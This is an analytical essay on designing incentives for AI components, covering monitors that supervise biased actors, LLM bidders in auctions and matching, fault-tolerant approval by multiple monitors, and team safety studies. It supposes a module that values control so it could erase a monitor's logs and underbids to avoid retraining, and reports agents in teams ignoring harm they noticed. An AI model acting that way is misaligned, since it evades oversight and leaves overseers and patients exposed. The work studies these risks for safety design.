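Bergemann and colleagues also consider a weak monitor that supervises a strong component, the actor. The actor sees the right action, a number between 0 and 1, but prefers a higher one by its bias b. The monitor can see b, perhaps by reading the actor's reasoning, but not the right action. It also has its own bias, w. The human sees none of this and can only decide what the monitor may do to the actor.

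The table shows the human's average squared error when the monitor's bias is 0.1. In the last row, the human offers the monitor a fixed menu of rewards.

| What the monitor may choose | Error if the actor's bias is 0.3 | Error if the actor's bias is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Let the actor act freely, or impose a default action | 0.090 | 0 |
| Any set of permitted actions | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Any reward for the actor | 0.010 | 0.010 |
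| A reward from the menu | 0 | 0 |

A monitor that can choose any reward will choose one that gives the actor the monitor's own bias. This helps the human when the actor is more biased than the monitor, but makes an unbiased actor worse.

The menu contains one reward schedule for each bias the actor might have, so the actor reports a bias by choosing a schedule. Each schedule cancels the reported bias for actions between 0 and 1. It also rewards two extreme actions, one far above this range and one far below it, by just enough that the actor takes them only if the report was false. If the report was true, the actor chooses the right action.

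Telling the truth is the monitor's only best choice when, for example, the actor's bias is 0.3, the monitor's is 0.1, and the higher extreme action is 1.8. If the monitor truthfully reports the actor's bias as 0.3, the actor takes the human's preferred action, which differs slightly from the monitor's, so the monitor's average loss is 0.01. If it reports 0.2, the actor takes the monitor's preferred action 90% of the time. But whenever the right action is above 0.9, the actor chooses 1.8, which raises the monitor's average loss to 0.056.

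The human doesn't need to know the monitor's bias, only an upper limit W on its size. The higher extreme action must be above

1 + W + √(W² + 2W),

which is about 1.56 when W is 0.1. The lower one is the same distance below 0 as the higher one is above 1.

The monitor, however, has to observe the actor's bias exactly. If it honestly misreads a bias of 0.3 as 0.2, the actor still jumps to 1.8 in a tenth of cases, and the human's average error is 0.081. This is almost as bad as the 0.090 with no monitor, and about twice the 0.040 that the same mistake would cause if the monitor could choose any reward. The actor also has to be able to take the extreme actions, since otherwise the threat of them wouldn't deter the monitor. And the actor has to follow its own reward even when this hurts the monitor, which an engineer can't assume if the two are copies of one model.

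## What components must be like for incentives to work

The menu that keeps a biased monitor honest works only if the actor follows its own reward, and every other mechanism so far relies on something similar. A proof that honesty is a dominant strategy compares payoffs. It predicts what a component will do only if four further claims are true:

- The component has stable preferences of its own.
- Those preferences are for the reward that the mechanism pays.
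- The component can find its best strategy, by reasoning or by learning.
- It expects the designer to keep to the rules.

None of these four claims is about the other components, because a dominant strategy is best for a component even if the others are irrational. Economists can usually take the claims for granted because they study people and firms, but none of them is obvious for software.

### Parts with interests of their own

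*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time. If somebody starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will go left instead. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is very good at blocking water, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

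An engineer can ask whether a component would behave differently if its incentives changed. The question hardly makes sense for parts that share one loss, such as attention heads, because changing the loss changes it for all of them at once. Calling the loss an incentive for these parts only means that training reduces it.

The number of objectives in a system matters more than the number of parts. An *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning, has a critic that estimates the reward from each action and an actor that picks one. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as maximising the critic's estimate for the action it picks, and the critic as minimising the squared difference between that estimate and the actual reward. Under their test, the actor and critic count as two agents with different goals. If the effects of actions changed, the critic would change its estimates,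 but the actor would behave as before unless those estimates changed.

An engineer who treats only the critic as an agent can make a serious mistake. The standard analysis of the critic's incentives then wrongly implies that the system doesn't act to influence its reward. The system does so because the actor acts on whatever the critic has learned about reward, even if the critic is accurate and has no incentive to influence anything itself.

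The test also distinguishes a component from the process that trained it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a reinforcement learning process is an agent while it is training a policy, but that the finished policy generally isn't, because its weights no longer change. Suppose a module learned to bid its true value in second-price auctions. If the engineer freezes its weights and switches to a first-price auction, it will keep bidding its true value and make no profit when it wins. The incentive acted on the training process, and the frozen module only repeats the behavior it learned. A language model might adapt without retraining, because it can read the new rules in its instructions, but this has to be checked for each model.

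### Whether a component wants its reward

Bergemann and colleagues offer three readings of the preferences in their theory. The literal reading is that a model's preferences are whatever its training reinforced. The metaphorical reading is that "preferences" is a compact way to describe stable choices, and needn't refer to anything inside the model. The normative reading is that maximising a consistent set of preferences is a benchmark for a coherent agent, and that strong AI systems competing in markets should move towards it because others could exploit them otherwise.

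The preferences researchers measure can depend on the prompt. This complicates mechanism design, because a component's type, which includes its preferences, then depends on both the model and its instructions. An engineer who rewrites a role description may create a new component whose preferences nobody has measured.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* challenges a simple version of the literal reading. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward to the task itself, for example a reward signal and no pizza to a pizza and no reward signal. He argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those may be about pizza rather than reward.

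A note added in 2023 limits the argument to methods such as PPO, which adjust behaviour directly according to the reward it earned. Chang and colleagues trained their bidding modules with PPO, so the argument applies to those modules. The question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, posted in reply to the essay, cites the writer Gwern's opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Part of this disagreement comes from considering different algorithms. A planner that predicts the reward from each plan and picks the highest is designed to maximise predicted reward. Language models are a harder case because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning could strengthen any reasoning they already do about how to get it.

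The dispute matters to mechanism design mainly after training. PPO makes a bid more likely if it earned more than expected, so if honest bids earn the most, training favours them whatever the module's goal. But suppose every task description in training includes a priority number that happens to equal the value of control. One module might learn to compute the value, and another to copy the number. Both would bid honestly throughout training and earn the same reward. If engineers later use the priority field for something else, the second module will bid falsely, even though honesty is still a dominant strategy and would earn it more reward.

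Turner's objection doesn't defeat the metaphorical reading, because that reading makes no claim about what goes on inside a component. Even on this reading, though, a model can choose coherently between outcomes and be indifferent to the number that a mechanism adds to its reward. The formula u = v + p is wrong for such a model, because p isn't part of its payoff. An engineer can test for this by changing the payments and seeing whether the choices change.

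### Alignment as equilibrium design

If motives are this hard to establish, an engineer might try not to rely on them. The economist Gary Becker explained crime by the likelihood and severity of punishment instead of the criminal's character. Similarly, an engineer can treat alignment as designing an equilibrium in which rewards, audits and penalties make good conduct the stable result of training.

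Suppose a solver doesn't know the answer to a question. It earns 0 for admitting this. A made-up answer earns it 1 if an auditor misses the error and loses it L if the auditor catches it. If the auditor catches a quarter of such errors, making up an answer earns 0.75 − 0.25L on average, so any penalty above 3 discourages it. If the auditor catches only 1%, the penalty has to be above 99.

This approach has the advantage of needing no theory of what the solver is like, but it does need a way to settle who was right when the auditor raises a flag. On questions that nobody can ever settle, the chance of getting caught is zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter dishonesty. The solver's behaviour on those questions depends on how it generalises from the ones where its errors were caught, so its character still matters there.

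### Reports that lead to retraining

The claim that a component expects the designer to keep to the rules is doubtful because, as AISI points out, developers can modify an AI system's goals in response to what it does, whereas most economic models treat an agent's goals as fixed. An AI system that knows it is in training may have reason to avoid having its goals modified.

Suppose again that control is worth 0.8 to a module because it could then erase the monitor's logs, and that the next-highest bid is 0.6. The module wins at a price of 0.6 whether it bids 0.8 or 0.61. Dominance guarantees only that the honest bid of 0.8 does at least as well within the auction, and here the two bids do equally well. But the engineers learn more about how much the module wants control from a bid of 0.8, and they may retrain it as a result. If the module cares whether it is retrained, it has a reason to bid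 0.61, even if the engineers keep every promise they made about the auction. To remove that reason, they would have to promise not to act on what they learn, which would defeat much of the purpose of asking.

A module that maximizes only its profit from the current auction wouldn't do this, which is one argument for training components to be short-sighted. Chang and colleagues did so for a different reason.

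### Strategies that are easy to recognise

Even when honesty is a component's best strategy, the component has to find that strategy, and people often don't. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by the economist Shengwu Li in which only about half of the bids in a sealed second-price auction were truthful and about 40% were too high. People did better when Li ran the auction with a rising price clock.

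In the clock version, the price starts at zero and rises, and each bidder decides at every price whether to stay or leave. The last bidder remaining wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last bidder left. If everybody follows their true values, the winner and the price are the same as in the sealed auction. Li explained the difference in behaviour with a stricter standard than strategy-proofness. Under this standard, as *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) describes it, a mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if, at any point where a participant could depart from honest play, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

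Suppose control is worth 0.8 to a module and the clock price has reached 0.5. If the module stays, with the plan of leaving at 0.8, its worst outcome is to get nothing, which is also what it is certain to get if it leaves now. Once the price reaches 0.8, leaving gives it nothing, and staying can't do better because it could then win only at 0.8 or more. The honest choice passes the test at every price, and the module can make it without predicting what the other bidders will do.

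The sealed auction fails the same test. If the module honestly bids 0.8, at worst it loses and gets nothing. If it bids 0.9, at best the others bid zero and it gains 0.8. The lie looks better when its best case is compared with the honest bid's worst case. The honest bid would also gain 0.8 if the others bid zero, but to see this the module has to go through the others' possible bids and compare the two strategies in each case.

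Li's standard doesn't fully explain why a clock makes bidding more truthful, however. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) tests a passive clock, which bidders watch while the rules of the sealed auction stay the same. This version isn't obviously strategy-proof, so Li's standard predicts no improvement. Yet the passive clock removed about half of the gap in truthful bidding between the sealed auction and a clock auction in which bidders see their rivals leave. Letting bidders decide as the price rose, which makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, removed only a further 12%, a statistically insignificant change. The paper's explanation is that a clock leads bidders to compare each price with the next, whereas submitting a single sealed bid doesn't prompt that comparison. If so, an engineer may get much of the benefit by changing how the choice is presented to a component,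 without rebuilding the mechanism.

### Language models in auctions

Zhu and colleagues ran both kinds of auction with language models as the bidders. Each auction had three bidders, whose values were whole-dollar amounts drawn at random from $0 to $49. In the clock version, the models didn't learn when other bidders left. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's true value.

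| Model | Sealed auction | Clock auction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models bid too low on average, whereas people tend to bid too high. The clock helped every model, and the worst bidders most. Zhu and colleagues chose older models because they still make enough mistakes to study.

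In the sealed-bid auctions, the models seem to have bid more out of habit than in response to the rules. Their most common written plan was to bid a little below their value to keep a profit, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. Zhu and colleagues also tested the models under other payment rules. With three bidders, equilibrium bids are two-thirds of the true value if the winner pays its own bid, the full value if it pays the second-highest bid, and twice the value if it pays the third-highest. The table shows average bids as a share of value.

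| Winner pays | Equilibrium | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemma 3 27B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own bid | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Second-highest bid | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 1.07 |
| Third-highest bid | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.07 |

The equilibrium bid triples from the first row to the last, but the models' bids barely change. By the test from *Discovering Agents*, these models were hardly agents with respect to the payment rule. If one of them had bid its exact value in the second-price auction, the auction's incentives would have done little to cause it.

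Reasoning models do respond to incentives. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's bids differed from the equilibrium by 0.1% on average when winners paid their own bids and by 0.2% in second-price auctions, so it changed its strategy with the rule. The bids of Llama-3-8B, a small model, were off by 55% in second-price auctions. GPT-5-mini did much worse when the item had the same value for everybody and each bidder saw only a noisy signal of it. Its bids were off by 15% under second-price rules and by 30% when winners paid their own bids. Truthful bidding isn't a dominant strategy in these auctions under either rule, and a bidder has to work out what winning implies about the others' signals.

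GPT-5-mini also produced no usable bids in the clock auctions. It stated the dominant strategy at the start but never finished answering at every price. A format that makes honesty obvious to a weak component can apparently hinder one that already recognizes the dominant strategy.

### What helps a model bid honestly

An engineer who can't change the auction can still change how it is described to the models. Zhu and colleagues tried twenty additions to the instructions for the sealed auction with their four older models. Without these additions, bids were off by about $3.20 on average, counting errors in both directions. Telling the models that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, reduced the average error to $1.95, and explaining what happens after a win and after a loss reduced it to $1.29. The evidence for these two effects is decent but not overwhelming, since neither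 is significant at the 5% level after correcting for testing all twenty.

Asking the models to think about what their opponents would bid raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93. This fits the theory. A dominant strategy doesn't depend on what the opponents do, so predicting their bids can't help a bidder and may distract it.

The models' written plans were a poor guide to which additions to the instructions worked. Bids improved after the models were told that their bid doesn't set the price, but none of the 600 plans they then wrote repeated the point. Asking the models to reason about the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned it from 2% to 43%, but the bids stayed about the same. An engineer who used the plans to judge whether the components understood the mechanism would have picked the wrong instruction.

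Newer models needed none of this help. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of three cents in the ordinary sealed auction, and many of their plans included a correct argument that honesty is dominant. But when the instructions described the same rule as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. It often misread the rule as requiring winners to pay their own bids, then correctly derived the equilibrium for that auction. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, and the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. A component that reasons well about the wrong rules may end up further from honesty than one that reasons little, so engineers should test a mechanism's wording as well as its mathematics.

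### Honesty where lying can pay

Experiments on matching suggest that models may instead be honest for reasons unrelated to the incentives. In *deferred acceptance*, a standard method for assigning students to schools, students rank the schools and each apply to their first choice. Each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choices. Ranking the schools truthfully is a dominant strategy for students, because a rejection never harms their chances elsewhere.

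Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared deferred acceptance with four other methods. Each market had five language-model agents on each side, all of whom knew one another's preferences, and they ran each combination of conditions 100 times. One of the other methods adjusts the result of deferred acceptance to make students better off, but participants can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. In an earlier experiment with people, 45% to 55% of participants were truthful under deferred acceptance and 65% to 70% under the adjusted version, the reverse of what the theory would suggest.

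The language models were truthful substantially more often than people under both methods. But their honesty didn't reliably follow the incentives either. *Top trading cycles*, a strategy-proof method in which students in effect exchange their priorities at different schools, didn't always produce more truthful rankings than the adjusted method, under which students can gain by lying.

High rates of honesty are welcome whatever their cause, but if a model is honest even when lying would benefit it, its honesty in a strategy-proof mechanism isn't evidence that the mechanism works. The model may have a general habit of reporting truthfully, or it may have failed to find a lie that would benefit it, even though full information made such lies easier to find. An engineer would want to know which, because the habit could persist as the model becomes more capable, while the failure probably wouldn't.

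Zhu and colleagues found some errors under deferred acceptance too. The four older models they tested put between 1% and 8% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. A short statement that rejections only redirect an application reduced the average error rate from 4.2% to 0.2%. Asking the models to plan for a first rejection raised it to 7.8%.

### Bidders that learn by trial and error

Many components don't reason about rules and learn only from their rewards. As with the modules that bid 100 and 0, a losing bidder may never learn to bid its true value, because every losing bid earns a reward of zero.

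This can make it profitable for a component to misreport its value to its own bidding module. Suppose a planner and a searcher compete for control, which is worth 0.5 to the planner and 0.6 to the searcher. Each reports a value for control to its own bidding module, which learns to bid by trial and error. Suppose also that the module given the higher value learns to win every time, while the other module's bids stay spread evenly between zero and the value it was given.

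| What the planner tells its bidder | Who wins | Average price | Planner's gain | Searcher's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the truth) | Searcher | 0.25 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | Planner | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

If both bidding modules played their dominant strategies, the planner would lose 0.1 by lying, because it would pay 0.6 for something worth 0.5. Here it gains 0.2, and control goes to the component that values it less. The auction is still strategy-proof for direct bidders, but the planner is choosing what to tell a learner, and the proof doesn't cover that choice.

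The result depends on the loser's bids staying low. An engineer can help by sometimes leaving out the strongest bidder, as Chang and colleagues did in their simplest test, so that weaker bidders win often enough to learn what winning is worth. The engineer can also have a program enter the stated value as the bid, which removes learning from the auction and makes honesty the planner's best choice again.

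### Designing for parts that fail

Some components will not act on their incentives, so a designer should ask how many faulty components a system can tolerate. A component is faulty here if its reports don't respond to its reward, whether because of a bug, poor training or a misreading of the rules.

When honesty is a dominant strategy, it remains the best strategy for working components however many others are faulty, but the faulty ones can still spoil the outcome. In a second-price auction for control, a faulty module that always bids 100 wins every time. The mechanism charges it, but the charge has no effect on a module that doesn't respond to reward.

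The median rule tolerates faulty modules much better. Suppose five modules have ideal search times of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 minutes, and the one whose ideal is 3 breaks and reports 1,000. The median rises from 5 to 8, which is still within the range of the working modules' reports, while the average would rise to almost 205. In general, the median stays within that range as long as fewer than half of the reports are faulty, because it can fall outside only if at least half of the reports lie beyond the same end of the range.

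The median rule also keeps any group of working modules from gaining by lying together, even when other modules are broken. A broken module's report acts just like one of the fixed ballots that Moulin showed a designer can add while keeping the rule strategy-proof, so the working modules still face a rule of the same kind.

For yes-or-no decisions, the designer has to choose which faults to guard against. If an action needs the approval of m out of n monitors, the system can tolerate n − m monitors that always refuse and m − 1 that always approve.

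| Approvals needed from five monitors | Monitors stuck on "refuse" it can tolerate | Monitors stuck on "approve" it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |

The two numbers add up to n − 1, so increasing protection against one kind of fault reduces protection against the other. Requiring unanimous approval makes sense when a wrong approval would be disastrous and a wrong refusal would only cause a delay. These numbers are based on the assumptions that the working monitors judge correctly and that a fault in one monitor doesn't make a fault in the next more likely. The second assumption is doubtful if the monitors are copies of one model.

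Mechanisms that rely on Nash equilibrium are more fragile, because a single faulty component can give the working ones a reason to lie. Maskin's mechanism depends on recognising a single objector. If one component is broken and always announces nonsense, a working component that objects is no longer alone, and the system turns to the contest of numbers. The working component can win that contest, so it can get its favourite plan by objecting falsely.

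A designer could repair this by expecting up to k faults. The system would then have to treat k + 1 objectors as k possible faults and one objection worth checking. To tell the objectors from the consensus by counting, it needs the consensus to be larger, so n − (k + 1) must exceed k + 1, or

k < n/2 − 1.

By this count, a system with five components can tolerate one fault, and one with ten can tolerate three. The condition is only a minimum, because the system must also prevent a faulty component from forcing through a plan that is bad for everyone, including itself.

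### Teams with a shared goal

A system can fail even if no part is faulty and no part has anything to gain by lying. In a study by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams of agents that shared a goal built hospital software that was much less safe than what one agent built alone. None of the agents had a separate reward that a mechanism could adjust, so the researchers changed how the team worked instead.

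Many natural changes did little. A group chat partly helped some models. Review by other coders, the manager or separate reviewers didn't close the gap, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work either. Giving that responsibility to one coder, with authority to change any file, worked for most of the models, and combining this with a written safety specification worked most reliably.

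To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, whether any noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any tried to fix it. They estimated how much of each arrangement's benefit remained after allowing for these three behaviours. The table shows the increase in the percentage of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team, for all five models together.

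| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points | Gain not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 24 | 4 |
| One coder responsible for safety | 26 | 6 |
| Written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Both | 32 | 12 |

Most of the difference between a single agent and a team came from whether anybody looked at the whole program and acted on what they saw. Even when agents in teams did notice harm, they were more likely than a single agent to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. This is partly a side effect of good behaviour, since engineers train agents to stay within their instructions. The specification worked differently. It didn't lead to more testing, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious. (These are statistical associations, and runs in which agents tested the program may have differed in other ways too.)

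Mechanisms in economics generally start after each participant has its information. In a team of AI agents, an agent must first have the job of gathering that information.

It is hard to predict from the model how much a team needs such a role. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the hospital task, but the smallest, 3 percentage points, when the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation. The other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points on the recommender task. Testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of this gap only for Claude Opus 4.7. Combining a responsible coder with a specification was again the most reliable remedy, but teams of Claude Opus 4.6 agents still scored 8 points below a single agent.
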